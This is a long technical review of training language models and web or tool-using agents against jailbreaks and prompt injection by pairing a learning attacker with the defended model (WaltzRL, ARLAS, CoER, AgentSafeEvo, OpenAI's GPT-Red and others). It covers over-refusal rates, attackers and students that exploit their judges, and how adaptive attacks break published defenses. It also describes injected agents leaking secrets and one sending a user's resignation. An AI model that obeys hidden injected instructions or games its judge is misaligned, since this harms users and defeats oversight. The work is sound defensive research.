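Improvement is the student's reward after the advice minus its reward before. Label is 1 if the adviser's labels match those of a separate judge and 0 if they don't, and format is 1 if the output has the required layout. The weights a, b and c are adjustable. If each is 1 and the format is always correct, the adviser's rewards are:

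| First answer | Adviser's labels | Revised answer | Adviser's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Correct | Good | 3 |
| Bad | Correct | Still bad | 2 |
| Good | Correct | None needed | 2 |
| Bad | Wrong | Good | 1 |
| Good | Wrong | Bad | 1 |

When the improvement term was not multiplied by whether the label was correct, the adviser's labels became less accurate during training. But the multiplication also cancels the intended penalty for making an answer worse, because the student revises a good answer only if the adviser has mislabelled it, and a wrong label sets the improvement term to zero. The adviser still loses the reward for a correct label, which gives it some incentive to leave good answers alone.

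Late in joint training, most first answers are already good, leaving too few bad ones for the adviser to learn from. WaltzRL therefore trains the adviser with the student frozen before training both together.

Compared with the base model, WaltzRL reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%. It also reduced over-refusal from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The adviser can help correct an unnecessary refusal by telling the student why the request is harmless, whereas an ordinary safety filter can only block answers. Detailed advice seems to be important, because a version that gave the student a stock sentence based on the true labels did worse. Pairing the adviser with the student without training already reduced both kinds of error, but the adviser intervened too often.

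These results come from the student and adviser working together, so a team has to deploy both models, and the adviser has to check every answer. An attack has to get past both models, which should make the system harder to break. WaltzRL draws its training prompts from a dataset, but a live tutor could write them instead. The adviser could then help the student resist attacks that would otherwise succeed every time.

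### Choosing the harmless share and the stopping point

A team needs to track two error rates, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless requests the student refuses. It should measure refusals separately on short questions such as XSTest's and on harmless prompts in jailbreak form, using prompts left out of training. It should also test the student's written answers. Before training, the team runs the student on each test and decides how much decline it will accept.

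A sensible starting mix is half harmful and half harmless, with the tutor rewriting half of each. The team saves the student at regular intervals, discards every version that exceeds a limit, and picks the remaining version with the lowest attack success. The invented figures below, in per cent, show how this works when refusals may rise by at most 5 points on either harmless set.

| Training steps | Attack success | Refused, short questions | Refused, jailbreak form |
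|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| 300 | 18 | 6 | 12 |

The team would choose the student from step 200. If they followed AdvGRPO's rule of stopping when the attack score levels off, they might choose step 300, because the rule doesn't take refusals into account.

If no version with an acceptable attack success rate stays within the limits, the team should read the refused requests before changing the mix. If those requests share a framing, the tutor should write more harmless prompts with that framing. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that adding ordinary harmless requests would help much less. If the refusals are spread evenly, the team can repeat the run with a larger harmless share, such as 60%. If refusals are well within the limits but too many attacks succeed, the team can try 40%.

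Small differences between versions are often noise. With 250 harmless prompts and a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so two versions tested on separate samples would need to differ by about 4 points for the difference to be clear. Training adds more variation. Across eight saved versions of one Self-RedTeam Llama student, compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts averaged 80.6%, plus or minus 7.1 points. Picking the best of many versions also favors lucky ones, so the team should retest its final choice on prompts not used in the selection.

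## Training agents against prompt injection

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task over many steps. A prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. A live tutor can prepare an agent for these attacks by writing the hidden instructions during training.

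Refusing is no longer a safe default, because the user's request is legitimate. The agent can't ignore the page either, because the page also contains the values and controls that the task requires (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *AdvSim2Real*). The agent has to use the information on the page without obeying the instructions hidden in it.

A program can often check whether a prompt injection succeeded, because the outcome is an action. *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that an injection works only if the agent makes a particular tool call with the right details, such as an email to the attacker's address. A program can search the record of the run for that call, then inspect the final state of the simulated inbox or shop to see whether the agent finished the user's task. This gives the models less room to exploit a judge's opinions, but the program detects only what its author anticipated.

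The student can also complete its task while the attack succeeds, for example by making a purchase but leaking a security code along the way. The most useful measure is therefore safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. In one test described below, an untrained model completed 61.1% of its tasks under attack but only 39.6% safely, so the attack succeeded in more than a third of the tasks the model completed.

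### ARLAS and its population of tutors

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains web agents in a simulated browser called BrowserGym. The students were Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion). Each student's prompt contained invented private details, such as a password. Before every action, the tutor added an injection to a random line of the page. If any of the invented details appeared in the student's next tool call, the run ended and counted as a leak.

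The student received a reward of 1 for completing the task without a leak and −1 for either leaking or failing. The tutor received 1 for a leak and −1 otherwise. Both received −1 when the task failed without a leak, so the game was not zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that. This design is useful because the tutor gains nothing by making the task fail without causing a leak. The drawback is that the student's penalty is the same for a harmless failure as for a leak.

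Small models rarely succeeded as either tutor or student at first, so both began by imitating successful runs from larger models and then trained with GRPO. Each student run used a tutor drawn at random from all the versions saved so far, to stop the student from forgetting old attacks. The tutor trained only against the latest student.

Wang and colleagues tested the Gemma student on new tasks against four tutors, one untrained and three trained in different ways. Average attack success fell from 19% to 12%, or to 15% when the student had trained against only the latest tutor. Average task completion, including runs without an attack, rose from 31% to 48%. Imitation alone raised completion to 44% but left attack success at 19%, so the drop in successful attacks came from reinforcement learning. The final ARLAS tutor still succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 55% against the untrained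 model.

### CoER: co-training followed by demonstrations

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) keep using earlier versions of both the tutor and the student, and add a final stage of supervised training. Both models start as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The tasks come from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and span seven sets of simulated tool-use problems in areas including banking, shopping and travel.

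The tutor can write only at marked places in tool results, once at each. When the student reaches one, the tutor sees its own goal, the surrounding text, the student's visible messages and tool calls, and its own earlier attempts in that run. It doesn't see the student's private instructions or reasoning. The run then continues, so if the student ignores an injection in one search result, the tutor can try something else in the next. With up to three injections per run against an untrained student, the tutor succeeded 38.8% of the time when it saw the student's actions and its own earlier attempts, and 29.6% when it saw neither.

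Automatic checks on the record of the run or the final state of the environment determine whether the attack worked and whether the student finished the task. They lead to these rewards:

| Outcome | Student | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | 1 | 0.05 |
| Task not completed, attack failed | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Attack succeeded | −1 | 1 |

The tutor gets the 0.05 only if its injections were in the correct format. Unlike ARLAS, CoER penalizes a harmless failure much less than a successful attack, but it still discourages giving up. A student that abandons every task averages −0.2. Suppose another student completes 40% of its tasks safely, falls for the attack in 40% and fails harmlessly in the other 20%. It averages 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.04 = −0.04, so even this rather vulnerable student scores higher than one that gives up.

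Training has three stages. First, the tutor learns from 3,995 conversations in which two larger models successfully attacked the untrained student.

Second, tutor and student train together by reinforcement learning. Some runs pair the two current models, and others pair a current model with a saved version of its opponent. As in ARLAS, old tutors guard against forgetting by the student, while old students give the tutor different behavior to overcome. The student also trains on fixed attack templates and on tasks without attacks. Zhang and colleagues use PPO for this stage because GRPO took seven to eight times as long per step when they trained students on the fixed templates. GRPO also produced a weaker student, with 36.9% safe completion under adaptive attack, compared with 46.7% for PPO.

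In the third stage, called refinement, the saved tutors attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zhang and colleagues keep the runs in which the stronger model resisted the attack and finished the task, and add some successful runs without injections. They then train the student to reproduce these 5,760 demonstrations, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning rather than on-policy learning.

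The table gives results as percentages. The tutor that generates the adaptive attacks has frozen weights but still adjusts its injections during each run.

| Student | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | Safe completion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.9 | 13.1 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained on fixed templates | 75.6 | 5.0 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Live tutor, current versions only | 80.0 | 4.6 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
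| Live tutor with saved versions | 79.2 | 4.4 | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| Full method | 80.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 76.2 |

The second and third rows compare a fixed set with a live tutor against the same adaptive attacker, which Liu and colleagues did not do in their work on chat models. The two students are about equally safe against fixed attacks, but the one with the live tutor does somewhat better against adaptive ones. Adding saved opponents brings a further small gain. Each row is a single trained model tested three times, so differences of two or three points could come from chance in training.

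Refinement made by far the largest difference. A separate experiment varied the student's starting point and the attacks the stronger models faced while producing demonstrations, but kept the stronger models and the number of demonstrations the same. The table shows the adaptive attack success rate in per cent.

| Student before refinement | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under saved tutors' attacks |
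|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Co-trained with the tutor | 9.0 | 0.25 |

The student in the top left was trained without a live tutor or a tutor's attacks, but it was still safer than the student that had only co-trained, against which 25.8% of attacks succeeded. A team with access to a more robust model should therefore consider demonstrations before co-training. The tutor contributes to the rest of the improvement by preparing the student and eliciting better demonstrations.

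Adaptive attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against GLM-5.2, the best of the stronger models, which Zhang and colleagues did not train. GLM-5.2 safely completed 81.5% of all the test tasks, compared with 76.3% for the fully trained student. CoER brought the student, a 9-billion-parameter model, close to GLM-5.2's level.

The 0.2% figure is a poor guide to how the student handles other attackers. In AgentLAB, an outside benchmark in which GPT-5.4 writes adaptive injections, attack success was 37.4% against the untrained model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after refinement. Refinement almost eliminated successful attacks in CoER's own test but lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by less than two percentage points. It also raised the student's safe completion rate on AgentLAB from 70.4% to 77.1%. Refinement was more effective against the fixed injections in the harder version of the InjecAgent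 benchmark, where attack success fell from 22.7% to 17.4% after co-training and to 2.0% after refinement.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a tutor further against the finished student, and its success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tutor started from one of CoER's own saved versions and, like the attacker in the test by Han and colleagues, had few successes to learn from. Making more attempts helped more than extra training. When four saved tutors made two attempts each, at least one of the eight succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

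### AgentSafeEvo: a tutor that builds the whole task

The tutors in ARLAS and CoER add text to tasks that already exist. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the tutor writes the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the results the tools return. Its attacks fall into six categories:

- direct prompt injection
- indirect prompt injection
- injection through tool descriptions
- misinformation
- harmful tool execution
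- jailbreaks in the user's request

The tutor and the student both start as Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The tutor first trains on about 10,000 attack tasks, which Gemini 3 Flash adapted from ordinary tool-use tasks, and about 10,000 harmless ones. Joint training with GRPO then uses 12,000 seeds, half of them harmless. For each seed, the tutor writes several tasks, and the student attempts each one several times.

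A 27-billion-parameter language model judges every attempt, which suits tasks the tutor has only just invented but gives up the reliability of a programmed check. The student gains 1 for staying safe and loses 1 otherwise, and it gains or loses another 1 depending on whether it met the legitimate part of the request. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns both points. The tutor's reward is the negative mean of the student's rewards on that task:

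tutor's reward = −(sum of the student's rewards ÷ number of attempts)

If four attempts earn the student 2, 2, 0 and −2, the mean is 0.5 and the tutor gets −0.5. If all four earn −2, the tutor gets 2, the highest possible reward, but the tied scores teach the student nothing. AgentSafeEvo therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the student's results vary:

weight = 1 + λ × (task's standard deviation − average standard deviation) ÷ largest difference from the average

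If three tasks from one seed have standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2, and λ is 0.5, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The method multiplies both models' advantages by these weights, which steers the tutor toward tasks of intermediate difficulty and makes the student learn more from them.

The tutor's reward can favor tasks that are merely impossible, a weakness that the weights reduce but don't eliminate. For example, a broken tool might make the student fail harmlessly every time. The student would then score 0, so the tutor would also get 0, which is better than the −2 it gets when the student handles a task perfectly.

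AdvSim2Real, the method of Hashmi and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. It takes a run that succeeded without an attack, replays it up to a chosen step, inserts the injection and rewards the tutor only if the run now fails. A third model writes the tasks and gets the highest reward for those the student solves about half the time. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter web agent's task completion rate from 23.0% to 30.7% under attack by Kimi K3, a large model not used in training, and from 74.9% to 81.3% without attacks. The attacked runs took place inside a model that simulates web pages, and Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether each task was still possible after the injection.

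AgentSafeEvo's main experiment compares its full method with training under a tutor that writes new tasks throughout but never learns. The table gives scores out of 100. Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of unsafe behavior, AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, and MSB contains attacks through tool names, descriptions and responses.

| Measure | Untrained | Frozen tutor | Full method |
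|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| Harm score, AgentHarm | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| Attack success, MSB | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | 53.6 | 61.4 | 66.5 |

Letting the tutor learn accounts for more than half of the full method's advantage on Agent-SafetyBench and MSB, where attack success without the task weights was 22.9% and 32.9%, respectively. This is some of the better evidence for a learning tutor, since the frozen one also supplied fresh attacks. But on AgentDojo, which tests injections in tool results, average attack success differs by half a point, about as much as it would between repeated runs. The student's gain there was mainly in task completion. Its planning also improved, with accuracy on the goal-directed tasks in ALFWorld rising from 30.3% to 43.7%,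 whereas training with the frozen tutor left that score almost unchanged.

After training, the student was still vulnerable to its tutor. On tasks built from 100 seeds left out of training, the final tutor's attacks succeeded 49.8% of the time against the student, compared with 92.6% against the untrained model.

Without CoER's refinement, the three methods give fairly similar results. A trained tutor's attack success fell by a relative 38% with both ARLAS and CoER's co-training, and by 46% with AgentSafeEvo. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks, models and tutors all differ. They suggest that co-training alone leaves an agent of this size vulnerable to a capable tutor, even when it trains against a population of earlier opponents.

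### The ChatGPT Atlas programme

Commercial developers use related methods on much larger models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's work on the agent in its Atlas web browser. The agent can click and type in the user's browser, so a successful injection could make it forward private email or send money.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a tutor to attack the agent. Before submitting an attack, the tutor tries it in a simulator, which runs the agent on the proposed text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The tutor then revises the attack and tries again, several times if necessary. Access to the agent's private reasoning gives the tutor an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see it. CoER's tutor cannot see it either.

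In one demonstration, the tutor planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the tutor can produce harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming.

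OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against the tutor, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It had released one retrained version to all Atlas users by December 2025. The company also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

The account gives no attack success rate before or after retraining, so a reader can't tell how much safer the agent became. It also has no figures for completed tasks, resistance to attackers other than the tutor, or how long each improvement lasts. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check the agent's confirmation requests.

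### GPT-Red and developers' test figures

OpenAI published much more detail in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a tutor that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as a recent GPT-5 model used for reinforcement learning. They call this the largest safety training run on record.

Each training step begins with an ordinary agent task, a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text, and a malicious goal. The tutor can change one tool result or a limited set of files. It tests draft attacks on the student, reads the results and submits a final attack. The tutor gets no reward if automatic checks find that the attack breaks the rules. The student resumes its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the outcome. The student's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

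The tutor trains against many different students. In early runs with only one student, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks, much like the tutors that Tava studied. Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. Students trained against a tutor that was still learning became more robust than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen tutor could test its drafts.

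GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI set out to protect, was not one of the students. According to OpenAI's companion post, *GPT-Red* (2026), the company used the finished tutor to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the model learned from a strong tutor that was no longer being trained. Earlier versions of the tutor had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post.

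OpenAI's own tests give very different impressions of GPT-5.6's robustness:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's new injections in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human injections from the same competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | The model resisted between about 50% and 89% |

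The 0.05% figure is the least informative for agents because it covers direct injections and comes from the tutor that supplied the training attacks. The last row is a harder test because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and left agentic coding out of training. Grading errors also lower these scores somewhat. OpenAI says the training did not harm the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but the post gives no numbers for either claim.

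GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants in the competition. An attack it developed in simulation also made a real vending-machine agent cut the price of an item to 50 cents.

Models trained this way have had few outside tests. In one, Zhang and colleagues' CoER experiments, an adaptive tutor succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 0.8% of the time. GPT-5.4 probably benefited from an early version of GPT-Red, yet Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. CoER's tutor learned by attacking a 9-billion-parameter student, so its low success rate probably reflects its own limits as much as GPT-5.4's defenses.

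Anthropic also trains against injections. Wallace and colleagues cite its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial reinforcement learning, which rewards models for resisting attacks from people, other models or real use. The most recent figures for Google come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which reports that attacks saved from a public red-teaming competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

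Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not take this as proof of safety. They built an attacker from teams of agents that share notes and improve one another's injections, and it found successful attacks on even the most robust models they tested, including Gemini with its external safeguards switched off. Their attacks asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model may be less likely to resist than an obvious theft. GLM-5.3 showed remarkably low resistance, although its predecessor had fallen for only 0.4% of the attacks in CoER's test.

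## Testing the student against adaptive attackers

A test result depends on the attacker as much as on the student, because a weak attacker makes any student look safe. CoER's final agent resisted almost every attack from the method's own tutor, but about one in seven of GPT-5.4's attacks succeeded.

### Twelve defenses under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it a large budget. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

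The team used four kinds of attacker. The first followed the target model's gradients. The second was a language model trained with GRPO against the target, much like a tutor training against a frozen student. The third was an automated search in which a model repeatedly rewrote the best attempts so far. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only change the agent's prompt. Spotlighting adds markers around trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed injections from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but the search succeeded at least 95% of the time with three of the four underlying models. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt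 Sandwiching, compared with 75% without any defense.

Defenses that train the model did no better. MetaSecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to ignore injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. The attacker trained with GRPO succeeded every time against both StruQ, another injection defense, and circuit breakers, which had looked strong against DAN's fixed jailbreaks. Training did slow the search, which needed a median of 37 queries for its first success against MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 against the ordinary Llama model.

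None of the 12 defenses was a student trained with a live tutor. The three trained models learned from attacks their developers had generated with a mixture of simple rules and optimization. Data Sentinel, a detector fine-tuned to catch an adversary that is trying to evade it, came closest, but the GRPO attacker got past it in every case. The paper also notes that in image recognition, only training that optimizes attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used there. This supports both using a live tutor and testing the student on attacks the tutor doesn't write.

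### A test plan

The team should write the plan before seeing any results and freeze the student before testing starts. The numbers below are suggestions for a chat model.

| Part of the test | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Requests | Sets aside at least 100 harmful requests that neither model saw in training |
| Unfamiliar attacks | Runs fixed jailbreaks from a source left out of training, an attack that revises single messages, and a conversational attack |
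| Fresh attacker | Trains a new attacker against the finished student |
| Judge | Uses a judge that played no part in training or in choosing the student, and has people check a sample of its verdicts |
| Budget | Allows 100 attempts per request, and reports success after 1, 10 and 100 |
| Harmless requests | Measures refusals on short questions and on prompts in jailbreak form, with the same settings as the attacks |
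| Comparison | Runs everything on the untrained model and on a student trained with a fixed attack set |

The test needs several types of attack because resistance to one often doesn't carry over to another. OPSA, for example, almost eliminated prefilling attacks but was no better than ThinkSafe against PAIR. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute CHASE's weaker results against PAIR to training the student on single messages.

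Published tests also use adaptive attacks less often than fixed ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their safety results for AdvGRPO's students on four fixed benchmarks. For agents, *CoDeL* (2026) tests a co-trained student, without retraining it, on two sets of injections that do adapt to the defense. These injections succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time.

A separate judge is necessary because the student may have learned to exploit the one that rewarded it. *DACE* (2026), another co-training method, uses GPT-4o as an independent judge when testing its tutor on unfamiliar models. But for safety tests on familiar kinds of attack, it uses Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training reward. It would make more sense to use the independent judge for the student too, since the student's safety is the main result.

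An attacker can also exploit a judge. The GRPO attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* raised its score against StruQ in a way that revealed nothing about the defense, and the team checked all its attacks by hand to rule out such false successes. Human checks should also cover attacks that appear to fail, because a judge that misses harmful answers makes the student look safer than it is.

An attempt here means one answer from the student that the attacker sees. Budgets differ widely between studies. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, allowed 10 rounds per web page, and their attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make 800 queries, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. If the attacker also trains against the student, the team should report those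 training queries separately. The team should also specify whether the attacker can see the student's weights, its output probabilities or only its answers.

A team that can afford human attackers should include them. People and the search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because many of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Among the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

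### The risk left in Self-RedTeam's students

All three adaptive attacks that Liu and colleagues ran on their students succeeded less often after training, with an average relative reduction of 31%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, the success rate fell from 88% to 80% for X-Teaming (a 9% relative reduction), from 30.5% to 18.5% for PAIR (39%), and from 55.5% to 33.6% for AutoDAN (39%).

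The risk after training depends on how often attacks still work, which a relative reduction does not show. AutoDAN still obtained harmful answers to a third of the requests, and PAIR to more than a sixth. A real attacker can choose the method, so the highest success rate is the best guide to the remaining risk. X-Teaming had the highest rate, still succeeding on 40 of 50 requests.

Even the 8-point improvement against X-Teaming could be noise, because its standard error would be about 7 points if the two results came from separate samples.

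X-Teaming's success rate is high partly because it tries ten plans of three turns each for every request. If a request counts as broken when any plan works, and the plans are independent and equally likely to succeed, then a success rate of 88% over ten plans corresponds to about 19% per plan, and 80% to about 15%. By this estimate, training made each plan about a fifth less likely to work, but an attacker with ten plans still succeeds on 80% of requests.

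### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker who can write 100 prompts will probably succeed against a student that resists 98% of attacks, even though most people would call that student safe. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

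To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 attempts with no successes. A benchmark with a few hundred prompts can't reliably distinguish a student that meets this limit from one that fails ten times as often.

The average success rate also does not show how failures are spread over requests. The table shows three invented students, each tested on 100 harmful requests. All three fail on 2% of attempts on average, and the last three columns give the expected number of requests on which each student fails at least once.

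| How the student fails | After 1 attempt each | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time on every request | 2 | 18 | 87 |
| 20% of the time on 10 requests, never on the rest | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Always on 2 requests, never on the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A patient attacker could get the first student to comply with almost any request. The third student has two specific weaknesses, which the team could find quickly and perhaps repair with more training. A report should therefore include the average success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, and the number of attempts used to measure that share.

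Real students fall between these extremes. When Wen and colleagues tested their student with X-Teaming, each strategy succeeded 43.0% of the time. If the ten strategies had been independent and equally effective on every request, at least one would have succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The actual figure was 85.4%, so attacks were much less likely to succeed on some requests than on others.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal and may do better on later attempts. Evaluators can reliably find the share of requests broken after 100 attempts only by making 100 attempts on each request.

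The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how widely the two measures can differ. In one challenge, participants broke GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching even though it looked almost perfectly safe by the average, with only 0.2% of submissions succeeding. At that rate, about 350 independent submissions would have an even chance of including at least one success.

### Training a fresh attacker against each finished model

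PAIR and X-Teaming adapt their prompts during an attack, but the models that write those prompts don't learn from one request to the next. A stronger test is to train a new attacker against the finished student. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran this kind of test on two defenses for each of five open reasoning models, the largest with 20 billion parameters.

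Neither defense uses a live tutor. Both train on about 100 pairs, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a saved jailbreak for it, plus 100 harmless requests. Output consistency training is supervised fine-tuning on the original model's response to the plain request, including its reasoning. Activation consistency training instead adjusts the model's internal activations. It minimizes:

loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of (activation on jailbreak − original model's activation on plain request)²

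The shared tokens are the formatting tokens, typically about six, between the user's message and the model's answer. When the student begins to answer a jailbreak, its internal state should therefore resemble the state that leads it to refuse the plain request.

For each finished model, Shah and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter attacker on 15 harmful requests, which took about 1,800 attempts. They then ran the attacker against the model on those 15 requests and 85 new ones. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each request, in eight sessions of five rounds, and read the model's replies and scores between rounds. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

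The table gives the percentage of requests broken. The fixed attacks are jailbreaks that don't adapt to the model.

| Model | Fixed: untrained | Fixed: output | Fixed: activation | Fresh: untrained | Fresh: output | Fresh: activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 51.0 | 2.4 | 100 | 36 | 14 |
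| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 88 | 57 | 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 97 | 15 | 0 |

Activation training did at least as well as output training against the fresh attacker on every model. Testing only with fixed attacks would have missed some of the difference between them. On Phi-4-reasoning, the two defenses did equally well against fixed attacks but were 15 points apart against the fresh attacker. On Gemma, they were three points apart against fixed attacks and 24 points apart against the fresh attacker.

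The same approach gave much worse results for prompt injection, where Shah and colleagues used more training data and a smaller attacker with eight attempts per task. An attack succeeded if the model began its answer with a word chosen by the attacker. With activation training, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 2.0% against Gemma, but the fresh attacker broke 59.3% of the tasks on Qwen3-8B and nearly all of them on Gemma (96.3% in one of the paper's tables and 100% in another). On gpt-oss-20b, output training was better than activation training against fixed injections, with attack success rates of 27.6% and 39.3%, but worse against the fresh attacker, at 57.4% compared with 37.0%.

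The fresh attacker seems to have been weak in some of the jailbreak tests. On Qwen3-1.7B with output training, it broke 36% of requests in up to 40 attempts each, while the fixed attacks broke 51%. A real attacker could have used the fixed attacks first. Teams should therefore let a fresh attacker start from known jailbreaks, and count a request as broken if any method succeeds.

The attacker also did better on requests it had practised on. Against Phi-4-reasoning with output training, it succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had trained on but only 6% of the 85 new ones. The first group is small, but the gap is too large to be chance. Someone who wants a particular request answered can train on it, so the success rate on new requests may understate the danger.

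Shah and colleagues scored the attacker with StrongREJECT during both training and testing, so the attacks could look more successful than they were if the attacker learned to exploit the judge. There is less evidence about harmless use. Models given activation training against jailbreaks lost between 3 and 8 points on MMLU, but MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal. In the injection tests, a task counted as safely completed if the model managed it in any of eight attempts, which is a lenient standard. Users need the agent to work every time, so the average rate of safe completion would be more informative.

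### What a negative result can show

A negative result shows that one attacker, with a stated budget and level of access, failed on one set of requests according to one judge. If the attacker breaks none of 100 requests, the team can be 95% confident that it would break fewer than about 3% of similar ones. This limit applies only to that attacker, not to one with a better method or more time. Shah and colleagues note that their defenses may fail against attackers with access to the model's gradients.

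A test can therefore never prove that a student is robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that the best evidence a test can give is that an attacker tried as hard as possible to break the student and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the attacker had a fair chance of succeeding.

Running the same attacker against the untrained model is a useful first check that the attacker works. The fresh jailbreak attacker broke 88–100% of requests on the five untrained models, so its failure against activation training on Qwen3-8B was not due to a general inability to attack. This check is incomplete because the attacker may succeed too rarely against a robust student to learn from its successes. The team can make learning easier by training the attacker first on the untrained model, then on increasingly robust saved versions of the student, and finally on the finished student.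 It can also reward partial progress, such as an answer that gives some of the requested information.

Stopping the attacker's training too soon can also make a weak defense look robust. The attacker trained against Data Sentinel plateaued early at a low score because the defense blocked its simple attempts. Midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked, then improved rapidly until it could bypass the defense.

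An attacker may also fail because it tries only one approach. Tava's tutor, for example, settled on one opening even against a frozen student. If the student has learned to refuse that opening, the attacker's failure is little evidence that the student can resist other attacks. A failure to break the student would be more convincing if several attackers were trained from different random seeds and each was assigned a different strategy.

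Even a thorough test applies only to the version of the student that the team tested. Further fine-tuning, a new system prompt or access to new tools can change how the student responds. The team will also want to train the student on any attacks that succeeded, so the next test will need new ones.
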